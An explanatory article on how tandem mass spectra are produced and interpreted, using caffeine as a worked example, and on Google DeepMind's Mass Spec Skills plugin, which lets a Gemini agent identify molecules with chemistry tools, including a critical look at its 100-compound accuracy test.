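# Google DeepMind's Mass Spec Skills: identifying molecules from tandem mass spectra with an AI agent

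## What a tandem mass spectrum records and why it does not name the molecule

Mass Spec Skills is a plugin that lets an AI agent identify small molecules from tandem mass spectra. An agent is a language model that plans steps, calls software tools and acts on their results. Brunck, Ganscha and colleagues (2026) announced the plugin on 25 November 2026 in *Identifying Molecules with Mass Spec Skills for Antigravity*. Antigravity is Google's platform for running agents on its Gemini models. In Google DeepMind's own test on 100 known compounds, the agent was right in about 97% of attempts, while Gemini without the tools or the internet was right in under 4%, as 杨 (2026) reported for the Chinese news site DoNews in *谷歌推出 Mass Spec Skills 质谱识别工具*.

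Chemists make a tandem mass spectrum, or MS/MS spectrum, by isolating one kind of charged molecule, breaking it up and measuring the masses of the pieces. The method works on traces of a substance, and by Yang's account a modern instrument can detect tens of thousands of molecular signals in a single sample. Chemists want to work out a structure from each signal, meaning which atom bonds to which, but most signals are never matched to one.

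### From the sample to a list of peaks

Caffeine is a convenient example because many laboratories have published spectra of it. Each molecule has eight carbon atoms, ten hydrogen, four nitrogen and two oxygen (C8H10N4O2). Emke and Brunner (2017) recorded one of these spectra, *Spectrum KW107903 for caffeine*, at KWR, a Dutch water research institute, and noted the instrument settings.

They first used liquid chromatography to spread the mixture out in time, so that only a few compounds reached the mass spectrometer together. The sample ran through a 15-centimetre column packed with particles that carry chains of 18 carbon atoms. Greasy molecules stick to these chains, while water-soluble ones wash past. Over 40 minutes the pump shifted the solvent from 95% water to pure acetonitrile, which washed off increasingly greasy compounds. Caffeine emerged after 5.873 minutes, its retention time,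 when the programmed mixture was still about four-fifths water. Retention time depends on structure as well as mass, so it can distinguish compounds that the mass spectrometer cannot, but the figure holds only for that column and solvent programme.

A mass spectrometer steers particles with electric or magnetic fields, which act only on charged particles, so the molecule needs a charge. Emke and Brunner used electrospray ionisation, in which a high voltage turns the liquid leaving the column into a mist of charged droplets. The solvent evaporates, and the caffeine molecule keeps an extra proton, which the 0.05% formic acid in the solvents helps to supply. Chemists write the resulting ion as [M+H]+, where M is the intact molecule.

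The instrument measures m/z, the ion's mass divided by its number of charges. For an ion with a single charge, m/z equals the mass. A caffeine molecule carrying two protons would appear near 98, half the ion's mass. With one proton, caffeine forms [M+H]+ at 195.0877, which is 194.0804 for caffeine plus 1.0073 for the proton. The 194.19 on a bottle of caffeine is an average over the natural isotopes of each element. Mass spectrometers separate isotopes, so the calculation here uses the most common isotope of each element.

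Molecules can also pick up ions other than protons, such as sodium. An adduct is the molecule together with whatever gave it its charge. Caffeine with a sodium ion, [M+Na]+, has m/z 217.0696. An analyst who mistook that peak for a protonated molecule would subtract the mass of a proton, get 216.0623, and search for the wrong compound.

Next the spectrometer lets through only the ions in a narrow window of m/z, here around 195.0877. These intact ions, called the precursor, fly into an inert gas, where collisions shake them until bonds break. This is collision-induced dissociation. The collision energy, here 35 electronvolts (eV), sets how hard the ions strike the gas. The instrument then measures the m/z of every charged piece and how many ions arrive at each value. The resulting spectrum is a list of peaks, each with an m/z and an intensity. A piece that breaks off without a charge produces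 no peak, so chemists must calculate its mass by subtraction.

### The arithmetic for caffeine

Protonated caffeine first loses methyl isocyanate, CH3NCO, which has a mass of 57.0215. The remainder then loses carbon monoxide, CO, with a mass of 27.9949:

195.0877 − 57.0215 = 138.0662

138.0662 − 27.9949 = 110.0713

*Protomer Formation Can Aid the Structural Identification of Caffeine Metabolites* reports that caffeine lost methyl isocyanate in every solvent tested. *Authenticity Assessment of Five Monofloral Honeys Based on Phytochemical Profiles*, which detected caffeine only in citrus honey, attributes the loss between m/z 138 and 110 to carbon monoxide.

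Whole numbers would not be enough to establish either loss. A piece of mass 57 could also be C3H7N, but that weighs 57.0578 and would leave a fragment at 138.0299. A piece of mass 28 could be nitrogen gas or ethylene, which would leave fragments at 110.0601 and 110.0349. Whether a measurement can rule these out depends on its accuracy, which chemists state in parts per million (ppm):

error in ppm = (measured m/z − calculated m/z) ÷ calculated m/z × 1,000,000

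Two laboratories' measurements of caffeine give an idea of the usual size. NMRFAM, a magnetic resonance facility in Madison, Wisconsin, processed both spectra. Its page *Outputs for Caffeine; LC-ESI-ITFT; MS2; CE* lists peaks from a public spectrum measured at the Helmholtz Centre for Environmental Research in Leipzig. That laboratory used an Orbitrap, which derives m/z from the frequency at which ions oscillate around an electrode. The other spectrum came from the Brazilian research institute FIOCRUZ, which used a QTOF, an instrument that times how long ions take to fly down a tube.

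| Ion | Calculated m/z | Orbitrap (error) | QTOF (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor, C8H11N4O2+ | 195.0877 | 195.0878 (+0.5 ppm) | 195.0876 (−0.5 ppm) |
| After loss of CH3NCO, C6H8N3O+ | 138.0662 | 138.0663 (+0.7 ppm) | 138.0667 (+3.6 ppm) |
| After further loss of CO, C5H8N3+ | 110.0713 | 110.0714 (+0.9 ppm) | 110.0720 (+6.4 ppm) |

An instrument would have to be off by about 100 ppm to confuse nitrogen gas with carbon monoxide at m/z 110, so either spectrum is accurate enough to distinguish them. The same accuracy narrows down the formula of the whole molecule. Ferulic acid, a plant compound with the formula C10H10O4, also has a protonated ion that rounds to 195, but its exact value is 195.0652, about 115 ppm below caffeine's. Small fragments can lie just as close together. *Gas-Phase Fragmentation Reactions of Protonated Cystine using High-Resolution Tandem Mass Spectrometry* identifies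 two fragments of the amino acid cystine at 74.02359 and 74.00582, which a low-resolution instrument would record as one peak.

### Why the peaks do not lead back to one structure

Measuring mass accurately cannot distinguish isomers, which are different molecules with the same formula and therefore exactly the same mass. The human body breaks caffeine down into theophylline, theobromine and paraxanthine, each missing one of caffeine's three methyl groups. All three have the formula C7H8N4O2 and a protonated ion at m/z 181.0720, and they differ only in which methyl group is missing. Geue, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distinguishing Isomeric Caffeine Metabolites through Protomers and Tautomers* that telling such products apart matters for assessing drug interactions.

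Fragmentation helps distinguish some of these pairs but hardly helps with others. *Protomer Formation* found that theophylline and paraxanthine both lose methyl isocyanate, leaving a fragment at m/z 124. According to *Effect of the Histone Methyltransferase Specific Probe BRD4770 on Metabolic Profiling*, theobromine instead loses isocyanic acid (HNCO) to give a peak at m/z 138, then carbon monoxide to give one at m/z 110. The first of these fragments has the same formula as caffeine's, so its calculated mass (181.0720 − 43.0058 = 138.0662) matches caffeine's to four decimals. The peaks at 138 and 110 therefore distinguish theobromine from its isomers, but distinguishing it from caffeine also requires the precursor mass.

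Chemists who need to be sure of a molecule's identity use another kind of measurement as well. Geue and colleagues easily distinguished the isomers by shining infrared light on the cooled ions. *Infrared Ion Spectroscopy Combined with Ion Mobility Spectrometry* (2026) describes an attempt to separate the three metabolites by how they drift through a gas under an electric field. The mixture split into four groups of ions rather than three, probably because a proton or hydrogen atom can sit in more than one place on the same molecule. The groups separated cleanly, but the separation did not show which compound each group came from.

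A fragment's formula also doesn't show which part of the molecule its atoms came from. Methyl isocyanate consists of a methyl group, a nitrogen atom and a carbon–oxygen pair. Caffeine has two nitrogen atoms that carry a methyl group and sit beside such a pair, so methyl isocyanate lost from caffeine could include either of them. Bier, Hartmann and Holschbach (2013), in *Collision‐induced dissociation studies of caffeine in positive electrospray ionisation mass spectrometry*, investigated the fragmentation with six versions of caffeine that contained deuterium, a heavier isotope of hydrogen, and one version with an ethyl group in place of a methyl. When a methyl group carries three deuterium atoms, a fragment that keeps the group appears about 3 units higher than usual, and a fragment that has lost it does not shift. Chemists can't use this method on an unknown compound because they have no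 labelled versions of it.

Atoms can also change places before a piece breaks off. *Protomer Formation* reports that hypoxanthine, a relative of caffeine, loses water even though the molecule is usually drawn with an oxygen atom double-bonded to carbon and no OH group. Hydrogen has to migrate to the oxygen first, so the lost water does not prove that the drawn structure has an OH group. *LLMs Depend on Specialist Tools for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in MS/MS Structural Elucidation* (Asher, Stienstra and colleagues, 2026) gives such rearrangements as a reason why rules about substructures cannot reliably predict an MS/MS spectrum, or work backwards from one. The paper contrasts MS/MS with nuclear magnetic resonance, where each signal mostly reflects the immediate surroundings of one atom and the contributions roughly add up. In a mass spectrometer, the charge moves, atoms rearrange,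 and several ways of breaking apart compete.

Which of them dominates depends partly on the settings. The FIOCRUZ spectrum, taken at 20 eV, has five peaks, the three in the table and two about one unit higher that fit ions containing one carbon-13 atom. The Leipzig spectrum has eight, including 151.0979, 123.0424 and 83.0604. Only three peaks appear in both. NMRFAM also lists a high-energy spectrum that Eawag, a Swiss water research institute, measured on the same Orbitrap model used in Leipzig. It shows further small fragments at 82.0525, 69.0447 and 68.0368. All these spectra are of one compound with one adduct. The fragments could differ again if a sodium ion took the place of the proton.

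Collections of spectra therefore hold many entries for the same substance. NMRFAM's page for the Leipzig spectrum lists 50 entries for caffeine, and Emke and Brunner filed a second measurement at 65 eV, *Spectrum KW107904 for caffeine*.

### What chemists already have on the compound

How hard an identification is depends above all on what others have recorded about the compound beforehand.

The easiest case is a molecule whose spectrum is already in a spectral library, a collection of spectra from identified compounds. Identifying the molecule then means comparing two lists of peaks, allowing for differences in instrument and collision energy. Asher and colleagues estimate that such libraries contain 10,000 to 100,000 distinct structures.

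Far more often, chemists know of the structure but no library has its spectrum. PubChem, the public catalogue of the US National Institutes of Health, lists about 100 million compounds, or between 1,000 and 10,000 for every one in a spectral library. A program can select every catalogued structure with the right mass as a candidate. Because these candidates have no measured spectra, the program must predict which fragments each would produce. 杨 reports that many currently unidentified signals come from molecules of this kind.

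Some compounds are not in any database. These can include new drug metabolites and the products of pollutants breaking down in the environment. To identify them, a chemist or a program has to propose a structure from the spectrum itself, which is called de novo generation.

An analyst with a new spectrum does not know which of these cases applies. If a library search finds no good match, the compound may or may not be in PubChem. Searching PubChem by mass will usually return some candidates even when the right one is missing, and one of them will always rank first. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of compound was tested.

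### Writing a structure down and checking an answer

Software needs molecular structures as text, and the common notation is SMILES, which writes a molecule as a string of characters. Emke and Brunner's record gives caffeine as `O=C1C2=C(N=CN2C)N(C(=O)N1C)C`. Letters stand for atoms, equals signs for double bonds, and parentheses enclose branches. Most hydrogen atoms are implied. The digits close rings. The 1 after the first carbon and the 1 after a later nitrogen show that those two atoms bond to each other, completing the six-membered ring.

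One molecule can have many correct SMILES strings, depending on which atom the writer starts from. MassBank's *Caffeine; LC-ESI-ITFT; MS2; CE* (2014), an entry in a public spectral library, gives `c12c(n(c(=O)n(c1=O)C)C)ncn2C`, with lower-case letters for atoms in aromatic rings. MassBank's *caffeine; LC-ESI-ITFT; MS2; CE* (2017) gives `Cn1cnc2N(C)C(=O)N(C)C(=O)c12`. A program that compared these strings letter by letter would classify them as different substances.

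The InChIKey, a fixed-length code that software computes from the structure, avoids this. All three records list the same InChIKey for caffeine, RYYVLZVUVIJVGH-UHFFFAOYSA-N. The first block of 14 characters encodes which atoms connect to which. Stereochemistry, the arrangement of those atoms in space, affects only the later part. For example, the two mirror-image forms of the amino acid alanine share the first block QNAYBMKLOCPYGJ and differ after it.

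Researchers usually count an identification as correct when the first block of the proposed structure's InChIKey, which encodes how the atoms are connected, matches that of the true structure. Asher and colleagues justify this by saying that MS/MS alone cannot distinguish stereoisomers, molecules with the same connections but a different arrangement in space. The test is therefore lenient where stereochemistry matters, as it often does for drugs, because it accepts the wrong mirror image as correct. It is strict about connections, so a program that answers theophylline when the sample held paraxanthine gets no credit, although the two differ only in the position of one methyl group.

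## How the Mass Spec Skills agent works through a spectrum

Before Mass Spec Skills, chemists already had software for every stage of an identification, with separate programs to clean spectra, search libraries, calculate formulas and break candidate structures apart. A single study can produce thousands of spectra, according to *准确率从 4% 暴涨至 97%！谷歌 DeepMind 给 AI 装上“化学外挂”，解锁质谱分析技能* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home). Someone still has to run the programs, feed the output of one into the next and judge the result. Mass Spec Skills gives that work to Gemini and leaves the calculations to the existing programs.

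### The release and its terms

IT之家 reports that Google developed the plugin with analytical chemists and built it on open-source tools from the mass spectrometry community. Brunck and nine colleagues signed the announcement. Researchers download the Antigravity application and then install the Mass Spec plugin. Companies can use it through an enterprise account, where staff sign in with Google Cloud credentials.

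Google is also offering 10,000 scientists six months of free access at the highest usage tier. Applicants must pass an eligibility check, and Google is granting access gradually. The offer doesn't seem to be specific to mass spectrometry. On 4 November, three weeks before the plugin came out, 박 (2026) described an offer with the same terms in *Google, Antigravity용 Cheminformatics Skills 출시*, a post on the Korean PyTorch forum.

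That post was about an earlier release in the same series. Google DeepMind started the series in May 2026 with Science Skills, a public collection for genomics, protein structure, chemistry and literature searches. On 3 November, *Agentic Cheminformatics with Google Antigravity* (Tsangalidou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Cheminformatics Skills, which help chemists search for compounds and design new drug candidates. Zoi Tsangalidou also signed the Mass Spec announcement. The series has since continued with skills for curating datasets and checking citations, which Mazumdar, Willmore and colleagues (2026) added on 1 December in *Google Antigravity*.

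### What a skill adds to Gemini

A skill is a folder of files that an agent can read and run. K-Dense, a developer with its own open-source collection, describes a typical one in *Can an AI Agent Run Your Mass Spec Pipeline?*, with an instruction file called SKILL.md, 16 ready-made scripts and six reference documents, all written for version 3.5.0 of the mass spectrometry package pyOpenMS. Google's skills are built similarly. *Google DeepMind Science Skills* (2026), a summary of the May collection, lists instructions, scripts and other resources for each specialised task.

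Much of the instructions' content is mundane. K-Dense has also written a skill, hosted in the directory skills.sh, for matchms, a Python package for cleaning and comparing tandem mass spectra. The skill lists which jobs suit matchms and which need another program. It also warns that older tutorials use names that later versions have dropped. A language model has probably learned from those tutorials, so without the warning it could write commands that no longer work.

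Instructions can also cover good practice. 박 gives an example from Cheminformatics Skills, which include an instruction to prefer splitting data by date when training a predictive model. The model is then tested on compounds that chemists made after the ones it learned from, as happens in real use.

An agent starts with only the name and a short description of each installed skill. When a request fits a description, the agent loads that skill's full instructions. It opens a reference document or runs a script only if the task requires it. This leaves room in the model's context, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. To chain skills, Gemini reads the result that a script returns as text or a file, then picks the skill for the next step.

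Antigravity packages skills into plugins for particular fields. According to 박, its science plugins can also include subagents and hooks. A subagent is a second agent that takes on part of a job, and a hook is a script that runs automatically at a set point, such as after every file edit.

Gemini needs the outside programs to calculate exact masses, search millions of compounds and simulate how bonds break, which IT之家 reports a language model cannot do on its own. The masses must be precise because some candidates are very close. In the formula calculation below, caffeine and a sugar derivative differ by only 0.0014 in m/z.

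### Which programs and databases the agent calls

The program names come from *97%的识别准确率，DeepMind让AI从质谱碎片中识别未知分子* (2026), a ScienceAI article on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易). IT之家 describes the same workflow without naming the programs.

| Program or database | What it is | What the agent uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| matchms | Python package for tandem mass spectra | Cleaning the spectrum |
| GNPS and MoNA | Public spectral libraries | Looking for a measured spectrum that matches |
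| SIRIUS | Program from the University of Jena | Working out the molecular formula |
| PubChem | Structure database | Finding structures with that formula |
| MAGMa and MetFrag | Programs that break structures apart on a computer | Comparing fragments with the measured peaks |
| RDKit | Open-source chemistry toolkit | Checking structures and masses |

NetEase does not break the list down by skill, so it isn't clear how many skills the plugin contains or which programs each one calls.

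It is also unclear whether Google has published the plugin's own code. An AI-generated summary on IT之家's article calls Mass Spec Skills an open-source tool, but the article applies the term only to the community software that the plugin uses. The earlier releases don't settle the question. Google DeepMind put Science Skills in a public repository under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone reuse and change the code. When 박 checked the repository on 4 November, the day after the announcement of Cheminformatics Skills, it had skills for querying PubChem and the drug database ChEMBL but not the new ones that use RDKit.

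### From the prompt to a library match

The researcher supplies a spectrum and describes the task in ordinary language, including the instrument's mass tolerance, the largest error allowed when matching masses. For the caffeine spectrum from Leipzig, the researcher might ask the agent to identify the compound from a file, stating that the spectrum was measured in positive mode with masses accurate to 5 ppm. The researcher does not have to configure any of the programs. Gemini turns the request into a sequence of steps and must pass the tolerance to each program that needs it.

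The agent first cleans the spectrum, because a detector records noise and stray ions along with the fragments. 网易 reports that Google DeepMind demonstrated the agent on a spectrum with 1,761 peaks, of which 19 remained after cleaning. matchms can filter out peaks and standardize the precursor and adduct details, leaving mainly the choice of how weak a peak must be before the program discards it. A low threshold leaves noise that later programs will treat as fragments, while a high one can remove a faint peak that would have distinguished two isomers. 网易 doesn't give the threshold or say whether the skill's instructions or Gemini set it.

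The agent then looks for the cleaned spectrum in GNPS and MoNA. Software scores each reference spectrum by cosine similarity, which measures how well its peaks line up with the measured ones. Gemini decides whether the best match is good enough. Caffeine has dozens of public spectra, so its best match would almost certainly be good enough, and the agent could go straight to checking the structure and writing its report. Google DeepMind's test used 100 known compounds that all have public reference spectra, so it mainly measures how well this route works.

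If no library match is reliable, the agent has to work out the structure from the spectrum. NetEase does not give the score at which the agent switches. If the cut-off were too lenient, the agent would accept a similar compound from the library and never search for the right one.

### Working out the formula

SIRIUS starts from the mass of the precursor. It looks for combinations of atoms whose calculated mass falls within the tolerance, which translates into a range of m/z values:

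half-width of the range = m/z × tolerance in ppm ÷ 1,000,000

For caffeine at 195.0877, a tolerance of 10 ppm gives a half-width of 0.0020 and a range from 195.0857 to 195.0897. At 5 ppm the range shrinks to between 195.0867 and 195.0887. Several formulas lie in or near these ranges:

| Formula | [M+H]+ | Distance from caffeine | Within 10 ppm | Within 5 ppm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C8H10N4O2 (caffeine) | 195.0877 | 0 | yes | yes |
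| C7H14O6 | 195.0863 | about −7 ppm | yes | no |
| C6H15N2O3P | 195.0893 | about +8 ppm | yes | no |
| C13H10N2 | 195.0917 | about +21 ppm | no | no |

C7H14O6 is the formula of methyl glucoside, a sugar with a methyl group attached. If the molecule contains only carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen, only this formula and caffeine's fit at 10 ppm, and only caffeine's fits at 5 ppm. Allowing phosphorus adds other formulas, such as the one in the third row of the table.

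A tolerance can also be too tight. In the QTOF spectrum of caffeine, the peak at 110.0720 is 6.4 ppm too high, so with a 5 ppm tolerance a program would fail to recognise it as C5H8N3+ and might treat it as noise. The researcher has to state a tolerance that the instrument meets for fragments as well as the precursor.

SIRIUS also uses the fragments to choose between formulas. For each possible formula, it builds a fragmentation tree, a diagram in which each fragment comes from a larger one by losing a particular group of atoms. It then scores the formula by how well the tree accounts for the peaks. A fragment can contain only atoms that were in the precursor, so the caffeine fragment at 138.0662 rules out C7H14O6, because the closest mass its atoms can produce is about 100 ppm away. Even a researcher who set the tolerance at 10 ppm should therefore get the right formula for caffeine if the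 spectrum contains that peak.

In this step, Gemini only has to specify the ion's adduct for SIRIUS, but if it gives the wrong one, every formula on the list will be wrong.

In Google DeepMind's demonstration, SIRIUS assigned the formula C20H21ClN6O, with an error of −1.5 ppm. The spectrum was in negative mode, in which the instrument measures negatively charged ions, usually molecules that have lost a proton. A molecule with this formula has m/z 395.1393 after losing a proton. The same ppm tolerance covers twice as wide a range at this m/z as it does for caffeine, and atoms can combine in more ways to form a heavier molecule, so the fragments matter more in choosing the formula.

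### From 845 isomers to one structure

The fragmentation tree for C20H21ClN6O had two key fragments, at m/z 162.1037 and 232.0283. 网易 gives only the masses, but a subtraction shows how they are related:

395.1393 − 162.1037 = 233.0356

233.0356 − 1.0073 = 232.0283

When the molecule produces the first fragment, the uncharged remainder weighs 233.0356. That remainder minus one proton has exactly the mass of the second fragment. The two peaks therefore fit a molecule that breaks in the same place each time, with the charge staying on either piece.

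The heavier half then lost hydrogen chloride (HCl) and isocyanic acid (HNCO). The molecule has only one oxygen atom, so it must have left in the isocyanic acid, along with a carbon and a nitrogen. The lighter half fits C9H12N3−, which contains nitrogen but no oxygen. The agent concluded that a urea group joined the two halves, which would explain all of this. A urea group is a carbon atom double-bonded to oxygen, with a nitrogen atom on either side, and it tends to break between the carbon and one of the nitrogens.

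The molecule loses isocyanic acid and also splits into two halves that add up to the whole, which strengthens the evidence for this. The loss alone would not have been enough, because theobromine also loses isocyanic acid, from one of its rings.

The agent then searched PubChem by formula alone for C20H21ClN6O and retrieved all 845 isomers. MAGMa and MetFrag compare such candidates with the spectrum by simulating broken bonds and checking which measured peaks the fragments could explain. 网易 mentions the two programs before the PubChem search, but they need a structure to break, so at least part of their work must come after it.

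The comparison with the peaks was not decisive, because some chemically implausible candidates explained 14 of the peaks, which together made up 97.7% of the total fragment intensity. A program that breaks bonds one after another can often find a piece with the right mass, even if the real molecule would never break that way. Some of the implausible candidates had no urea group, and so no reasonable way to lose isocyanic acid.

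Checking the candidates' functional groups and bonds reduced the list to five structures. All five contained the urea group and differed in where the parts of the molecule were attached. The agent used other fragments to choose among them, and its report set the two most likely structures side by side.

Gemini contributed most in this part of the demonstration. Software can pick out all the structures with a urea group when instructed to, but a chemist would normally have to notice first that the spectrum indicates one. However, Asher and colleagues consider this kind of reasoning, from a lost piece to a substructure, unreliable. If the inference had been wrong, the agent would have thrown out the right structure along with the implausible ones.

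The final choice of structure is less certain than the formula. Isomers that differ only in where the urea group attaches to one of the halves would split into halves of the same mass, so the two key fragments could not distinguish them. 网易 does not name the fragments that did, and it mentions no reference sample or other type of measurement that confirmed the answer. The demonstration shows how the agent narrows 845 structures to one, but not how often its choice is correct.

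### Checking the structure and writing the report

Before reporting a structure, the agent uses RDKit to check that it is chemically valid and to recalculate its formula and exact mass. Language models write structures as text and can drop a character. Emke and Brunner's SMILES string for caffeine ends in `N1C)C`, where the final C is a methyl group. Without that C, the string is still valid but describes paraxanthine, which is 14.0157 Da lighter. The recalculated mass would reveal the mistake because it would no longer match the precursor.

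The check can catch mistakes in writing down a structure, but it cannot detect a methyl group in the wrong place. All 845 isomers in the demonstration would pass it.

The agent's report includes drawings of the structures and the evidence for them, so that a chemist can review the whole chain of reasoning. Anyone can verify some of it by recalculating a ppm error, repeating the PubChem search or subtracting one peak from another. Assessing Gemini's explanation of why one isomer fits better than another takes a chemist's judgement, and a fluent explanation can make a weak case look strong. EconoTimes' *Google’s Gemini 3.8 Flash Matches Frontier Models at 97% Accuracy* (2026) notes that chemists remain responsible for reviewing the candidates.

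### When no database holds the molecule

If nobody has catalogued a molecule, neither the library search nor the PubChem search can identify it. The agent can still return a predicted formula, peak labels and a detailed table of annotations, according to IT之家. It can also point to parts of the structure that the fragments support. EconoTimes describes the results as candidates for a chemist to assess and says they do not by themselves confirm a new molecule.

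If the right structure in the demonstration had been missing from PubChem, the formula would still hold, since SIRIUS derived it from the spectrum. The masses of the two halves and the argument for a urea group between them would also hold. A chemist could start from these findings, perhaps by making a few likely molecules and measuring their spectra.

The agent might not notice that the right structure was missing, because PubChem would still have returned the other isomers. Neither 网易 nor IT之家 describes a step that tests whether the right structure is on the list. 网易's list of programs also doesn't include one for de novo generation, so any structure from outside the databases would have to come from Gemini itself or from the chemist.

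### Using single steps

Researchers can also use each stage separately. IT之家 mentions removing noise from a spectrum, labelling its peaks and comparing isomers. For instance, a chemist who already knows that a sample contains either theophylline or theobromine doesn't need a library search or a formula. The chemist could ask the agent only to compare the two structures with the measured peaks, then check the answer by looking for the fragment at m/z 124 or 138.

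## DeepMind's test on 100 known compounds

Google DeepMind measured how often the agent gets the structure right by giving it 100 spectra of known compounds. EconoTimes describes the rules in the most detail, and IT之家 reports the same results and adds a detail about internet access.

### How the test worked

Google DeepMind took the spectra from the Enamine REAL MS/MS collection in MassBank of North America (MoNA), one of the two public libraries that the agent searches. DeepMind confirmed that PubChem had an entry for each structure and left out spectra with too few useful fragments.

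DeepMind tested three Gemini models. Gemini 3.8 Flash is a lightweight model, while Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon are frontier models, the industry's term for the most capable ones. Each model was tested with neither the internet nor the skills, with the internet only, and with both. Each spectrum was attempted three times. If that means three times per model in each condition, every accuracy figure is based on about 300 attempts, and the whole test included about 2,700.

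An answer had to match the true structure exactly, but EconoTimes does not define an exact match. If a match required the right stereochemistry as well as the right connections between atoms, the agent must have taken the stereochemistry from a database entry or guessed it, unless most of the compounds have only one possible spatial arrangement.

Any run that lasted more than an hour counted as a failure, so the error rates may include slow runs as well as wrong answers. The limit probably affected the models without skills more, because they had to work out their own method and write their own code. Some limit makes sense for a tool meant to handle thousands of spectra per study, since a single agent taking an hour per spectrum would need almost seven months to process 5,000.

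Google DeepMind excluded temporary infrastructure and quota errors from the results. This is reasonable because a server outage is unrelated to an agent's skill at chemistry, but it means the accuracy figures cover only the runs that such errors did not interrupt. Long runs with many requests are more likely to hit a usage limit, and they may also be the harder ones. EconoTimes does not report how many attempts Google DeepMind excluded.

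### The Enamine REAL collection

Enamine's REAL Space is a catalogue of molecules that the chemical supplier expects to be able to make to order, most of which nobody has made yet. According to BioSolveIT, a software company that works with Enamine, the catalogue contains more than 94.5 billion compounds. Enamine delivers in three to four weeks, and more than 80% of syntheses succeed.

The catalogue can be so large because a computer generates it by applying 173 tested reaction protocols to 202,620 reagents and building blocks that Enamine has in stock. Pairing every item with every other would give about 20.5 billion combinations. Many pairs do not react usefully, but joining three pieces instead of two gives far more combinations.

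If the spectra in the MS/MS collection are real measurements, they can cover only a tiny part of REAL Space, because a laboratory can only measure compounds that someone has made. MoNA accepts both experimental and computer-predicted spectra. EconoTimes calls the test spectra recordings, which suggests they were measured, but neither EconoTimes nor IT之家 reports who produced them, on which instrument or at what collision energy.

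These details affect how hard the test was. Laboratories that build spectral libraries usually measure purified compounds, so their spectra contain few peaks from other substances. A spectrum from blood or soil can include fragments of a second molecule that passed through the same m/z window. If the Enamine spectra came from purified samples, the agent had cleaner data than it would get from many real samples.

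The test also used only one of MoNA's collections. *Comparative Analysis of Formula and Structure Prediction from Tandem Mass Spectra* (2026) tested prediction programs on 76,196 MoNA spectra and chose the library partly because its contributors use different instruments and protocols. A single collection probably varies much less, so these results reveal little about how well the agent handles spectra from other laboratories.

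Chemists assemble the Enamine compounds from ready-made pieces, often joined by amide or urea groups that tend to break in the mass spectrometer. The molecule in Google DeepMind's demonstration, for example, has two halves joined by a urea group. Such a molecule splits into recognisable pieces, although these may not show where a chlorine atom sits on a ring. Many plant compounds, by contrast, consist of fused rings with no obvious joint. EconoTimes suggests that the agent could help teams looking for drugs among natural products, but a test on Enamine compounds does not measure how well it would work for them.

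### Results

| Model | No internet, no skills | Internet only | Internet and skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | under 4% right | under 25% right | about 97% right |
| Gemini 4 Argon | under 4% right | about 67–75% right | about 97% right |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | under 4% right | about 67–75% right | about 97% right |

EconoTimes reports the internet-only results as error rates, and the table shows them as accuracy. Argon and Carbon were wrong on about 25% to 33% of attempts, and Flash was wrong on more than 75%.

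Without the internet or the skills, each model got fewer than 12 of about 300 attempts right. IT之家 concludes that the models cannot reliably work out a structure from a list of peaks alone. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined other language models on the same task in *How well can off-the-shelf LLMs elucidate molecular structures from mass spectra*, and attribute its difficulty to complex fragmentation patterns and the enormous variety of possible molecules.

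The low score also makes it unlikely that the models had memorised the answers. MoNA is public, so its records could have been in Gemini's training data. But a model that had memorised them could have recognised many of the spectra without tools, and none of the three did.

### How much the skills add

IT之家's headline presents the result as a jump from 4% to 97%. Between those two figures, however, the models gained both the internet and the skills. The internet-only results make it possible to estimate how much the skills added:

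| Model | Gain from the internet | Further gain from the skills |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | under 25 points | over 72 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | about 63–75 points | about 22–30 points |

For the two frontier models, most of the improvement came from internet access. They could presumably work out that they needed to calculate a formula, query PubChem and compare candidates, and then write the code themselves. Flash mostly failed to do this without help. The skills gave it a tested procedure and ready-made scripts, so it no longer had to invent a method for every spectrum.

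The skills still helped the frontier models, whose errors fell from between 25 and 33 per 100 attempts to about 3. Flash with the skills also did better than either frontier model with only internet access, which matters to a laboratory that wants to use a cheaper model.

EconoTimes and IT之家 report no results for the skills without the internet. Without it, the agent could have used local programs such as RDKit to check masses and structures, but it would have had no list of candidates to test because it could not have searched PubChem or an online library. The skills would probably have added much less offline than they did with the internet, so the two gains in the table are not independent.

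It also isn't clear whether the internet-only models could download matchms and MetFrag. If they could, the further gain comes mainly from Google's instructions and scripts. Otherwise, part of the gain comes from having the software, and a chemist who installed the same programs for the agent might get some of the benefit without Google's plugin.

### Fewer tokens per attempt

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and developers usually charge by the token. Google DeepMind found that the skills cut the tokens generated per attempt by nearly three quarters for Flash, by half for Argon and by nearly a fifth for Carbon. This is probably because a model that runs a finished script does not have to write and correct its own.

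The saving is larger when measured per correct answer, because failed attempts also use tokens:

tokens per correct answer = tokens per attempt ÷ share of attempts that are correct

With the skills, Argon used half as many tokens per attempt, and its accuracy rose from 67–75% to 97%. It therefore needed about 2.6 to 2.9 times fewer tokens per correct answer. The reduction was about 1.6 to 1.8 times for Carbon and around fifteen times or more for Flash, whose accuracy without the skills was below 25%. These calculations assume that Google DeepMind compared the skills with the internet-only condition, but EconoTimes does not specify which condition was used.

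Generated tokens are only part of the cost. The model also has to process the skills' instructions and each program's output, and the programs need computing time. The total cost may therefore have fallen by less than these figures.

### How precise the 97% is

With only 100 spectra, a few easy or hard ones can shift the result noticeably. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a confidence interval. The simplest formula gives a 95% interval of 93.7% to 100.3% for 97 correct answers out of 100, which cannot be right because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

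centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured accuracy, n is the number of spectra, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.97 and n = 100, the centre is 0.953 and the half-width is 0.037, so the interval runs from about 92% to 99%.

Google DeepMind made three attempts per spectrum, but the attempts are not independent, because an agent that misidentifies a compound from its spectrum once will probably do so again. Treating them as independent, with 291 correct answers out of 300, would give an interval of 94.4% to 98.4%, which is too narrow.

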